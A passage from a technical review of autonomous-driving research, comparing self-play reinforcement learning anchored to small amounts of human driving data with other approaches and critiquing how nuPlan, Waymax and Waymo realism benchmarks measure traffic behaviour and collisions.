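Most planners therefore treat one or two nearby drivers as people and everyone else as obstacles. One of the recorded merges that Schwarting and colleagues studied has two active cars and 50 obstacles. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), each automated car accounts for its influence on a single human driver and holds everyone else's actions fixed. This simplification is often sensible, since a merge usually depends on one gap. It fails when the driver making the gap is worried about the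 car behind, which the planner has classed as an obstacle.

Fisac and colleagues reply that the grid calculation suits parallel hardware, and that a car could store the answers in advance for situations it might meet. Reinforcement learning also does this work beforehand. Training a level-2 driver may take a long time, but the trained network needs only one quick calculation per decision, no matter how much reasoning the other drivers did during training.

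### Putting driver models into reinforcement learning

Toghi and colleagues keep the social part of these models but drop the explicit prediction. Their automated cars receive a reward with separate weights for their own driving, for other automated cars and for human drivers. The cars learn by deep Q-learning from the last ten observations. Each car trains for a while with its partners' policies frozen, and then all of them receive the new version. Merging became safer and traffic flowed better than with selfish cars, although too much altruism made traffic worse. Toghi and colleagues argue that such cars learn to model human decisions implicitly, from experience. But the human drivers in that experience are simulated, so what the cars learn about human decisions depends on how realistic the simulation is.

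*Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (August 2026) makes the prediction explicit again. It trains a policy that uses several possible movements of each nearby car to decide when to accelerate or change lanes. Adrien (2026) reports in *Conduite autonome*, on the French site Techno-Science, that the prediction module learned from 2,325 trajectories recorded on German motorways. Its forecasts are inputs to the policy and also steer it away from unrealistic actions during training.

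In the standard test, the policy collided in 0.1% of runs, compared with 0.7% to 2.7% for four other learning methods. With traffic 50% denser, the rates were 0.3% and 1.8%. The difference was largest in an emergency-braking test, where the policy collided in 1.0% of runs and two competing methods in about 24%. Forecasting several outcomes clearly helped in this simulation. However, although the policy had learned to anticipate several possible human reactions, the surrounding cars did not plan. They followed formulas, IDM and the lane-changing rule MOBIL, with constants fitted to the motorway recordings.

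Replacing the formulas with a more faithful model of people may not produce a better policy. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (October 2026) fits models of human driving to the same motorway recordings and has them control the traffic on a simulated three-lane highway with 20 cars, where a policy trains by deep Q-learning. Each driver model can then be rated by the policy it produces as well as by its resemblance to people, and the paper's title states the conclusion that the two are different. This is awkward for supporters of explicit driver models, who have mostly judged their models by how well they predict human driving.

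## The case for self-play tied to recorded human driving

Recordings of human driving can shape the policy itself, as well as control the surrounding traffic or help the ego vehicle predict it. In this approach, the policy trains by self-play with a small penalty for driving unlike people. Supporters want the policy to learn from the experience that self-play easily generates while moving toward the conventions human drivers already share.

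### Why a policy can drive well with copies and badly with people

In two-player games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it does not matter which equilibrium self-play reaches, and a short proof shows why. Let u be the first player's payoff, which the second player tries to minimize. Suppose self-play could end at either of two equilibria, (x, y) or (x′, y′), where the first letter in each pair is the first player's policy. Then

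$$u(x,y)\;\ge\;u(x',y)\;\ge\;u(x',y')\;\ge\;u(x,y')\;\ge\;u(x,y)$$

Each step holds because no player at an equilibrium can gain by changing only their own policy. For example, the first player cannot do better against y by switching from x to x′. The chain ends where it began, so all four payoffs are equal. The last step also holds for any policy y′, so x is safe against every opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that in a balanced game, such a player will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

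Both drivers can lose at a merge, so the guarantees self-play offers in two-player zero-sum games do not apply. A policy trained only with copies of itself can learn one convention for who yields, and more training with those copies will not prevent crashes with drivers who follow the opposite convention.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, produced this failure in a small traffic game. Ten agents crossed a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent scored badly when moved to a group that drove on the other side. But when the training also rewarded agreement with 20 observed actions from the group an agent was about to join, self-play reliably found that group's convention.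 Twenty actions are far too few to learn driving by imitation, but they were enough to indicate the side of the road, and the agents learned the rest through self-play.

Using so little recorded data depends on the assumption, stated by Lerer and Peysakhovich, that the group already follows some stable equilibrium. Human drivers fit this assumption well when choosing which side of the road to use, but less well when judging how small a gap justifies pulling out.

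Larger-scale evidence comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players need each other's support to win. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play to train an agent that was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version, their self-play agent did poorly among six agents built from human games. The 2022 project added a penalty for departing from human play and entered two agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one agent and six humans in each game. The two agents had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. This is better evidence of compatibility with people than any of the driving studies below, because no person drove in those studies.

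### The anchor and the penalty

The most thorough test of the method in driving is by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They first fit an anchor policy τ to recorded human driving, by adjusting a network until it gives high probability to the actions people took. They then freeze the anchor and train a new policy π from scratch by self-play, minimizing

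$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\rho_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the weights of the policy network. The first term is the ordinary PPO loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward. The reward is deliberately minimal, with 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. In the second term, o is what a car observes, and the expectation is taken over the observations the policy encounters during self-play. The anchor therefore influences the policy even in situations that no recording contains, although it is extrapolating there. The weight λ is 0.075.

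The divergence D_KL compares the two policies' probabilities for each action a:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policy matches the anchor. Suppose the anchor slows down 60% of the time in some situation. The divergence is 0.19 for a policy that slows down 30% of the time and 2.1 for one that slows down 1% of the time. The penalty is therefore small when the policy shifts the balance between human options, but large when it abandons one.

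In a single merge, a small penalty can determine which convention two drivers learn. Suppose that, as in the study, a driver who goes earns 1 if the other waits and loses 1 if both go, and that in the recordings ramp drivers go 95% of the time and main-road drivers 5%. If two untrained drivers each go half the time, neither can earn more by changing. With λ = 0.075, the penalty moves them toward the human convention, and the ramp driver learns to go more than 99% of the time. The same penalty is too weak to overturn the opposite convention once it has formed. If the ramp driver's probability of going has already fallen below about 42%, and the main-road driver's has risen to match, training settles with the ramp driver going only 9% of the time. Preventing that outcome would take a λ of about 0.13. These thresholds apply only to this toy game, but they suggest that the penalty should be present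 from the start of training, as it was in the study.

Starting self-play from a copy of the human policy does not replace a penalty for deviating from that policy. Bakhtin and colleagues found that Diplomacy agents that started this way but had no penalty still drifted away from human-compatible play.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first applied the method to driving, using 30 minutes of human data and 200 training scenes. In those scenes, a policy trained without an anchor to human data collided 4% of the time when driving among copies of itself and 24% of the time when the other cars replayed human recordings. With the anchor, the rates were 3% and 10%. The simulator was slow, so five days of training produced only about 140 million steps. The later study trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent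 to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues studied how much human data the anchor needs. They took nine-second scenes from Waymo's public dataset and used only the path of the recording car, which an expert human was driving. They fitted anchors to between 10 minutes and 30 hours of this driving, then tested each resulting policy on 10,000 unseen scenes, both among copies of itself and among cars on log replay. A collision counted as at-fault if the other vehicle was ahead and the ego vehicle was moving toward it, so being hit from behind did not count.

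| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | All collisions with replayed humans | At-fault collisions with replayed humans | Left the road, with replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days (SMART, imitation only) | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

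Thirty minutes of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The at-fault rates for 30 minutes, three hours and 30 hours are too close to rank. Ten minutes was too little, since total collisions rose even though at-fault collisions fell.

On its own among replayed cars, the 30-minute anchor reached its goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, while the policy trained with it did so in 97%. The unanchored policy also succeeded in 97% of scenes, because it collided more often but left the road less often. Which of these two policies is better depends on how serious each kind of failure is. Running over the edge of the road at low speed is usually less serious than a crash, and the anchor also made crashes milder. Of the unanchored policy's 213 at-fault collisions, 23% changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious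 injury becomes much more likely. The best anchored policy had 62 at-fault collisions, and only 2% were that severe.

### Human pace or human conventions

The anchored policy also drove much more slowly, finishing a scene in 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 for the unanchored one. A policy rewarded only for reaching its goal and avoiding crashes will hurry, because later rewards count for less. Along the direction of travel, the unanchored policy was on average 13 m from the human's position at the same moment, while the anchored policy was less than 6 m away.

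In log replay, the other cars repeat their recorded movements, so they don't brake for a car that rushes ahead of the recorded schedule and ends up in their way. The anchored policy could therefore have fewer collisions in this test just by keeping a human pace, without having learned who gives way to whom. Cornelisse and colleagues did see it yield at intersections and avoid cutting in, but they judged this from videos.

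Thirty minutes of recorded driving also contains few examples of drivers negotiating with each other. It amounts to 200 scenes, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky report that more than 70% of trajectories in the Waymo dataset never cross another vehicle's path. If the 200 scenes are typical, fewer than 60 show the recorded driver dealing with crossing traffic. That may be enough to learn which side of the road to drive on, but it seems too little for learning the many smaller conventions of a busy junction.

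Results in IDM traffic, which does react, are less favourable to the anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues ran this test on the 200 unseen scenes with the most crossing paths:

| Human driving used | At-fault, replayed humans | At-fault, IDM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The three-hour anchor nearly halves at-fault collisions with replayed humans but barely changes them in IDM traffic. If it had made the policy more careful in general, collisions should have fallen about equally in both. The difference is consistent with the anchor teaching human conventions, which IDM cars don't follow, but also with it mainly teaching the policy to keep to the recorded schedule.

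Another comparison shows that a policy can score well with replayed humans without being generally competent. The team trained some policies with only one car learning and all the others replaying recorded human driving. These policies had the fewest at-fault collisions with replayed humans, 0.2% to 0.3%, but collided more often than the anchored policies when copies of themselves drove the other cars. They had learned to cope with traffic that never responds. The anchored policies came close to that score without training against replayed cars, which is more impressive than the score itself. Cornelisse and colleagues treat the replay test as a proxy and leave open how well it predicts behavior on real roads.

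The unanchored policy is also a weak baseline because its reward had no terms for speed, comfort or lane-keeping. GIGAFLOW, by contrast, used designed penalties with randomized weights to get careful driving without human data. The study shows that half an hour of recordings can replace some of that design work, but it does not show that an anchored policy would outperform one trained with a well-designed reward.

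### The other ingredient is maps

Thirty minutes of human driving was enough only because the policy trained on many scenes. Each scene supplied a road layout, the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and a goal for each vehicle, set to its final position in the recording. When Cornelisse and colleagues increased the number of scenes from 10 to 50,000 and kept the 30-minute anchor fixed, at-fault collisions with replayed human drivers fell from 14% to 0.7%.

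Policies without an anchor improved just as much. The main results give their final collision rate as 2.1%, which matches the 213 collisions counted in 10,000 scenes. That figure is more credible than the 0.5% to 1% in the paper's discussion of maps, which would leave the anchor little to add. In the 200 difficult scenes, the number of maps mattered more than the anchor. Increasing the training scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut the unanchored policy's at-fault rate from 46% to 5%, and adding the 30-minute anchor then brought it below 3%.

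The 50,000 scenes come from about 125 hours of recordings. In most of them the policy never imitated the human driving, but it started where real vehicles started and headed for the places those vehicles went. "Thirty minutes of human data" is therefore accurate for the anchor but understates what the method took from human traffic. But maps and starting positions are much easier to obtain than clean demonstrations, and a developer could generate many of them artificially.

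### A large traffic model as the anchor

An anchor fitted to half an hour of driving is trained on very little data. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses as its anchor a version of the traffic model SMART, trained on Waymo's full set of recordings. The anchor's input covers the whole scene, while each car's policy observes only its own surroundings. For every car at every moment, the anchor gives a probability for each of 200 short movements, so the policy gets detailed feedback long before it crashes or reaches a goal.

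SPACeR penalizes the policy's divergence from the anchor and adds a reward of log τ(a) for each action the policy takes, which is higher for actions that are more likely under the anchor. Nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. On the Waymo realism test, a policy with only the task reward scored 0.70. Adding the likelihood reward alone gave 0.69, and adding the penalty alone gave 0.73. A likely explanation, also given in the paper, is that people respond sensibly to the same situation in different ways. Rewarding likelihood pushes the policy toward the most common action, while the penalty preserves the variety.

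In the main comparison, SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, against 0.716 for the 2024 method and 0.766 for the best imitation model. SHRED's and GIGAFLOW's realism scores came from a different setup and are not comparable. SPACeR's policy was also about 50 times smaller than the imitation model and simulated traffic nearly ten times as fast. This helps anyone who wants realistic traffic to train or test other policies, because the larger, slower model is needed only while SPACeR trains.

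The anchor's quality mattered surprisingly little. With a reference model of only 300,000 parameters, which itself scored 0.64, the policy still reached 0.73. Cornelisse and colleagues similarly found that increasing the data from 30 minutes to 30 hours did not improve their policy's realism, which stayed at about 0.725. Both results fit the idea that self-play can find various ways of driving by itself, and the anchor determines which one the policy learns.

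The results do not show that SPACeR's policies are safer around people. During the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements, so the anchor was not the only source of human behavior in training. The realism test also produces some odd scores. In one scene that Chang and colleagues describe, the recorded driver turned into a car park while SPACeR's car continued legally down the road, and the car lost points for poor use of the map.

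### Human faults

People speed, tailgate and look at their phones. A policy anchored to recordings of their driving might learn these habits, and critics can fairly question anchoring it to drivers it is supposed to improve on.

How much of a fault survives depends on what the reward measures and on how the penalty is written. Suppose people make some mistake 5% of the time and it costs 1 point of reward. For a single decision with λ = 0.075, the penalty used by Cornelisse and colleagues leaves the best policy making that mistake 0.35% of the time. SPACeR measures the divergence the other way round, D_KL(π‖τ), which averages over the policy's own choices. If Q(a) is the expected reward for action a, the best policy is then

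$$\pi(a)\propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

and with the same λ the mistake occurs less than once in ten million decisions. But if the reward takes no notice of the mistake, both versions copy it at the full 5%. Tailgating that never ends in a crash costs nothing under a reward that counts only goals, collisions and leaving the road. For such habits the anchor is the policy's only teacher, so it will pass on bad ones along with good ones.

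The experiments show anchored policies both correcting and copying faults in the recorded data. In the recordings that Cornelisse and Vinitsky used, replaying the reconstructed human actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, mostly because of noise in the data. Their anchored policy left the road in only 2% to 4% of cases, but the rate rose as they increased the penalty's weight. In the 2026 study, replaying the human actions after rounding them to the simulator's set of moves took the car off the road in 1.2% of scenes. The anchored policies left the road in 1.1% to 1.4% of scenes, and the unanchored one in 0.6%. The anchored policies seem to have learned this fault from the data, though much of it may be measurement error rather than bad driving.

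Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, studied small two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Anchoring self-play to a chosen equilibrium brought the trained policy almost exactly to that equilibrium, without weakening its play against the strongest opponent. When the fixed anchor was not an equilibrium, the trained policy was open to exploitation. A network fitted to human driving is almost certainly not an equilibrium either. Designers could reduce λ late in training, once the policy has settled on human conventions, so that the reward can remove more of the remaining faults. This would work in the merge example because neither driver gains by departing from the convention once both follow it.

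### Local habits

An anchor also carries the driving habits of the place where its data was recorded. Wang and colleagues describe a policy trained only to imitate recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. In Boston, it drifted into the oncoming lane and crashed head-on.

The policy then trained by self-play on a map of the new city, with the old city's imitation policy as its anchor and no recordings from the new one. In a move from Boston to Singapore, this raised the share of cars that reached their goals from 42% to more than 90% and made the driving more like that of Singapore's drivers. The anchor did not keep the policy on the wrong side of the road, because the map's lanes and the goals placed along them meant that driving there earned less reward.

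However, most of the improvement came from staying on the road, and the policy drove all the moving vehicles in the main tests. A map shows which way a lane runs but not whether local drivers let people in at a merge, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture remains hard to capture this way. If an anchor needs only half an hour of driving, developers could record a new one in each city. They would do better to record merges and junctions than ordinary traffic, where most drivers never have to settle who goes first.

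## Whether the standard simulated tests can tell the approaches apart

Nearly all the scores that supporters of these approaches cite come from simulation. A simulated test, like training, needs a traffic model, and the test designer's choice of model can hide the difference the test is meant to measure.

Suppose two policies reach the merge when there is no gap. One has learned to negotiate, so it signals, edges over, and merges if the driver on the main road slows down. The other has only learned to wait. If half of real drivers would slow down, the first policy would merge at once half the time. But neither a replayed car nor an IDM car slows down for a car that is only edging over, so in a test with either kind of traffic, knowing how to negotiate gives the first policy almost no advantage.

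### nuPlan's two kinds of traffic

Most comparisons between approaches use nuPlan. *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark, set out two modes with these kinds of traffic. In the non-reactive mode, all other road users are on log replay. In the reactive mode, the other vehicles start from their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the centre of a lane at the speed IDM gives them. Pedestrians and cyclists stay on log replay in both modes because their behavior is often uncooperative and therefore hard to model, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on the benchmark.

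*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) says that log replay greatly overstates how aggressive drivers are, because a replayed car never gives way, and that IDM cars are too accommodating.

The CaRL comparison included the human driver's recorded path on that set of 1,118 scenes, called Val14. The path scores 93.53 when the other road users replay their logged movements and 80.32 when IDM controls them. The ego vehicle moves the same way in both cases, so its comfort, speed and progress are the same, and the lost points must come from collisions and near-collisions.

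These collisions happen because the ego vehicle repeats the recorded drive while the IDM cars depart from it. An IDM car chooses its own route, so a car that turned off in the recording may go straight on and slow down for a queue. Suppose it slows to 8 m/s with the ego vehicle 20 m behind, repeating a human's steady 12 m/s. The ego vehicle hits it in five seconds, and nuPlan counts the collision as at-fault, although the human would have braked. The score of 80 therefore measures how well a car does when it cannot react to traffic, and beating that score in IDM traffic does not show that a policy drives better than a person.

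*nuPlan-R* replaces IDM with a traffic model learned from recordings. The table shows the results on Test14-hard, a set of 272 difficult scenes, next to the log-replay scores that *DriveZero* lists for the same planners:

| Planner | Log replay | IDM | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 65.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 69.7 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 76.0 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
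| The recorded human's own path | 86.0 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 15 points in IDM traffic and loses to it by 6 in learned traffic. PDM-Closed is an extension of IDM, which may help it among IDM cars. Since changing the traffic model can shift the gap between two planners by 21 points, a lead of a point or two in one kind of traffic is very little evidence about which training method is better.

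*nuPlan-R* presents its learned traffic as the fairer test. It may be, but the scores under learned traffic are suspiciously close to those under log replay. The learned model controls only the cars that interact most strongly with the ego vehicle, and the rest stay on log replay. The human's path could score highly because the learned cars behave like people, or just because they seldom stray far from the recording. Telling which explanation is right requires sending the ego vehicle somewhere the human did not go.

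### Training both ways in one simulator

The most direct comparison of fixed and learning traffic comes from *DriveZero*, a September 2026 report from the carmaker Xiaomi. Its driving policy, DriveRL, has 5.7 million parameters and receives the exact positions of up to 96 road users. (DriveZero itself is a second network, which learns from DriveRL to drive using cameras.) Xiaomi trained DriveRL with PPO on about 920,000 nuPlan scenes, with log replay in half of the simulated worlds and IDM in the rest. The policy loses reward for collisions and leaving the road, and gains it for reaching a goal. It also receives a smaller reward at each step, which is the product of six scores for things like comfort and keeping to the speed limit, so a high score on one cannot make up for failing another.

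The Xiaomi team tested this version and the self-play version, in which the policy also drives up to ten surrounding vehicles, on three sets of scenes in both of nuPlan's modes:

| Test | Only the ego vehicle learns | Best self-play version |
|---|---|---|
| Val14, log replay | 95.16 | 95.09 |
| Val14, IDM | 94.25 | 93.92 |
| Test14-hard, log replay | 89.97 | 90.04 |
| Test14-hard, IDM | 89.18 | 88.96 |
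| Test14-random, log replay | 94.50 | 95.04 |
| Test14-random, IDM | 95.00 | 95.63 |
| Average | 93.01 | 93.11 |

The results are a tie. The self-play version's lead comes almost entirely from Test14-random, which has only 261 scenes. Turning one of those scenes from a complete failure into a perfect score adds 0.38 points, and the self-play version's gain in each mode is equivalent to fewer than two such scenes.

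The average also gives those 261 scenes as much weight as Val14's 1,118. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by organizers of a new driving benchmark, warns that simple averages hide choices like this one, and that a ranking can depend on them. Here, counting every scene equally changes the ranking and puts the ego-only version ahead, 93.87 to 93.81.

Other details favor self-play slightly. Its score of 93.11 is the best of four self-play versions, and the other three averaged between 92.2 and 92.4. For every run, the team reported whichever saved version of the network scored best. The self-play versions also had twice as many updates. They ran a quarter as many worlds at once, but up to eleven cars learned in each, so they could collect up to five and a half times as much experience. However, the best self-play version trained without the cars that brake to a stop without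 warning, which were part of the ego-only version's setup. These differences make the comparison less controlled than it looks, but they don't suggest a large effect in either direction.

### Is the test to blame?

The Xiaomi team expected self-play to help because rule-based and replayed cars do not respond like real drivers. They attribute its small benefit to nuPlan, where IDM drives the background vehicles and more natural interaction therefore does not raise the score.

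As stated, this explanation covers only three of the six tests, because the other three use log replay. It extends easily to those, since replayed cars are even less able to negotiate. But the extended explanation predicts a tie regardless of what self-play taught the policy, so the tie is not evidence for it.

Another result in the same report does show that nuPlan's score can fail to reflect a real improvement. In a separate set of runs, the team added a reward for obeying red lights. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, because nuPlan's score does not account for red lights. This result does not show whether self-play produced better driving.

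The tie has at least two other possible explanations. The ego-only version had trained in the same two kinds of traffic that the test uses, which may have offset a real advantage for self-play. Or self-play may add little to ordinary driving, most of which involves no negotiation. BehaviorBench, a benchmark paper, found that following the lane is nearly enough to solve Val14.

The team uses self-play for its road vehicles. It has deployed DriveRL on a small fleet, with a policy trained on its own recordings, and demonstrated it on a crowded city street. This choice is some evidence for self-play, since it reflects what experienced engineers believe. But the team gives no road results for an ego-only version, so the deployment can't settle which approach is better.

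An experiment could show whether the standard tests hide a difference between the two approaches. Researchers would freeze a policy from each approach and test both in traffic that neither had trained with and that responds early to a merging car. A learned model such as SMART could control that traffic at first, though people in linked driving simulators would be better. *Driving is a Game* already tests its planner among log-replay, rule-based and SMART traffic, so the first version needs no new technology. The researchers would decide beforehand which scenes require negotiation. If the Xiaomi team is right, self-play should lead in those scenes when the traffic is human-like, and the lead should shrink or vanish when IDM controls the traffic instead. If the two policies perform equally well in every scene with both kinds of traffic, the standard tests were probably not hiding a difference.

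The experiment would need several training runs of each kind with equal computing budgets, and separate scenes for choosing which saved networks to test. It would also need many more test scenes. If one policy collides in 1.4% of scenes and the other in 1.0%, each would need about 12,000 scenes to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both on the same scenes would reduce that number somewhat, but Val14 would still be much too small.

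### Collisions that developers blame on the benchmark

When a good policy fails only rarely, its developers can look at every failure. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this for GIGAFLOW and gave these causes for its collisions:

| Cause, according to the developers | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| The scene began with road users overlapping, or sensor errors put one inside the car | 9 | 78 |
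| Other road users made the collision unavoidable | 6 | 104 |
| The policy could have avoided it | 0 | 5 |
| Total collisions | 15 | 187 |
| Scenes tested | 1,118 | 44,097 |

The 104 Waymax collisions, 55.6% of the total, involved IDM cars doing things like swerving straight into the ego vehicle. In nuPlan, four of the six collisions involved pedestrians on log replay who walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action, and the other two involved cars running red lights. On this account, GIGAFLOW was at fault for about one collision in every 8,800 Waymax scenes.

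Some of these attributions are easy to accept. If two road users overlap at the start of a scene, no policy could avoid the collision, and a program can check for the overlap. The recorded human drives "collide" in 0.61% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW, and it is very unlikely that so many of those drivers really crashed. The developers also released videos of all the failures they reported, so anyone can review their judgements.

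The claim that the collisions were unavoidable needs more support. Waymax's IDM cars steer along their recorded paths, so one that changed lanes in the recording will change lanes again, even if the ego vehicle is now in the way. GIGAFLOW was on average almost 6 m from where the human had been at the same moment, so it was often in a position that the other drivers had not had to allow for when their paths were recorded. This difference in position isn't bad driving in itself, but a more cautious policy might have responded to the other car's drift by dropping back, and reviewing only the last second before impact would not reveal that.

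Researchers could check this by rewinding each of the 104 scenes three or four seconds and having a search program look for any sequence of actions that avoids the crash, much as Xie and Liu searched for safe routes through their intersection. They could also run other policies in the same scenes, and if any policy got through a scene, the collision there was avoidable. Until someone does this, the 55.6% figure is the informed opinion of people with an interest in the answer. They also reviewed only their own policy's collisions, so it would be unfair to subtract the excused ones from GIGAFLOW's total without doing the same for its rivals.

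A larger problem is that reviewing collisions reveals only the traffic model's errors that hurt the policy. IDM also makes errors that help the policy, by braking hard enough to prevent crashes the policy would otherwise have caused, and a review of collisions misses these. A fair audit would also count how often the ego vehicle forced other cars to brake hard, perhaps using the braking limit that Hoel and colleagues set for their truck.

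The audit shows convincingly that these benchmarks can barely measure further improvement. If only five of 187 collisions reflect the policy's own mistakes, a policy that made half as many mistakes would have almost the same collision rate, because most of the collisions result from the benchmark itself.

### What realism scores leave out

If IDM and log replay make poor test traffic, designers need a way to tell whether a replacement is better. The usual measure is the realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares 32 simulations of a scene with what really happened.

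The score covers nine quantities. Four describe movement (speed, acceleration and their turning equivalents), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions), and two describe position on the map (distance to the road's edge, and leaving the road). For each quantity and each road user, the organizers make a histogram of the values in the 32 simulations and look up how probable it makes the recorded values x₁, …, x_T:

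$$m=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat p(x_t)\Big)$$

Here p̂ is the share of simulated values that fall in the same histogram bar. The final score is a weighted average of the nine results, in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

The histogram pools all moments of the simulation, so that a system does not lose points for a manoeuvre that is right but a second late. As a result, even perfect copies of the recording score below 1, which is why the recording itself scores only 0.722. If a car spent half its time at 5 m/s and half at 10 m/s, the histogram for an exact copy would give each speed a probability of one half, and m would be 0.5.

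The score rewards traffic that moves like recorded traffic, in all its variety. That is a sensible goal, but it differs from driving well. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, self-play alone scored 0.68, self-play with an anchor 0.725, and the imitation model SMART 0.755, yet SMART's cars collided with each other far more often than those of either self-play policy. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that rules can do fairly well too: SUMO, a widely used simulator that relies on formulas, got 0.653 on the challenge's 2024 scoring.

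For testing a driving policy, the most serious omission is a separate controller for the ego vehicle, which is instead driven by the traffic model under evaluation. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future version use a separate policy. A traffic model that controls every road user can predict that the ego vehicle will wait, send another car through the gap, and then make the ego vehicle wait, whereas in a real test the policy driving the ego vehicle might take the gap itself.

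*ReactSim-Bench* measures what happens then. Its developers collected 2,636 nuPlan scenes in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording in a way that requires others to react. They compared each traffic model's performance there with its performance when it controlled every vehicle. The figures are the average number of cars per scene that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault:

| Traffic model | Model controls every vehicle | Ego vehicle departs from the recording |
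|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK (SMART with further training) | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| MTR (built to predict movements) | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG (an early diffusion model) | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| Log replay | – | 0.983 |

SMART's collisions rise elevenfold, partly because *ReactSim-Bench* deliberately chose manoeuvres that would cause trouble and its ego vehicle follows a set path without braking for anyone. The ranking of the models is more informative, because it shows that a higher realism score doesn't guarantee better test traffic. CATK resembles the recordings more closely than SMART but reacts no better. MTR matches recorded movements less well than CTG but has less than a quarter as many collisions once the ego vehicle departs from the recording.

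The challenge also scores only some of the road users in each scene. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that it sometimes leaves out those whose behavior affects the ego vehicle. When the paper included them in the scoring, some simulations that had looked good turned out to be worse.

Counting collisions is also a flawed way to measure reactions, because real drivers don't always avoid a car that does something foolish. Montali and colleagues point out that some drivers are distracted, and that a bad planner should sometimes crash in realistic traffic. A traffic model that always swerves out of the way would score very well on *ReactSim-Bench* and make every policy look safe.

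There is no record of how people would have responded to things the ego vehicle never did. For this reason, *ReactDrive* (2026), which generates video of traffic reacting to a chosen manoeuvre, uses human judges. They compared pairs of videos and preferred its reactions to a rival system's in 96% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the reactions look right to people, but finding out whether drivers would really have reacted that way requires performing the manoeuvre in front of them.

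## Whether trained policies cope with drivers they have not met

A policy's score in one kind of traffic is a poor guide to how it would drive in another. Researchers can check this by cross-testing, in which they freeze a policy and test it with several traffic models, including some that were absent from its training. A lower score in unfamiliar traffic means little by itself, because the new traffic may be harder for every policy. Researchers therefore need to compare the drop with that of other policies tested in the same traffic models, ideally including one that was never trained.

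Suppose drivers are trained on the merge in two separate self-play runs, with the earlier payoffs. In run A, ramp drivers learn to go first, and in run B, main-road drivers do. Within either run, the two drivers in each merge earn 1 point in total. If a ramp driver from run A meets a main-road driver from run B, both go, and they lose 20 points in total. In the opposite pairing, both wait and earn nothing. Testing each run's drivers only with each other would reveal neither problem.

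### Laser tag with unfamiliar partners

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to measure this mismatch. They trained pairs of agents in small grid games, where each agent had its own network and treated the other as part of its environment. They repeated the training with different random seeds, then tested every first player with every second player. If D is the average reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

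$$R_- = \frac{D-O}{D}$$

In their laser tag game, each agent sees only part of the map and earns a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The training runs differed only in their random seed. On the smallest map, two agents from the same run earned 30.44 points between them, while two from different runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%.

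The loss was small in two other games, one about collecting apples (0.3%) and one about finding a route (2.2%), presumably because those games need little coordination. Driving includes some situations that need little coordination and others that need more, so a policy could keep its lane well in any traffic and still fail at merges.

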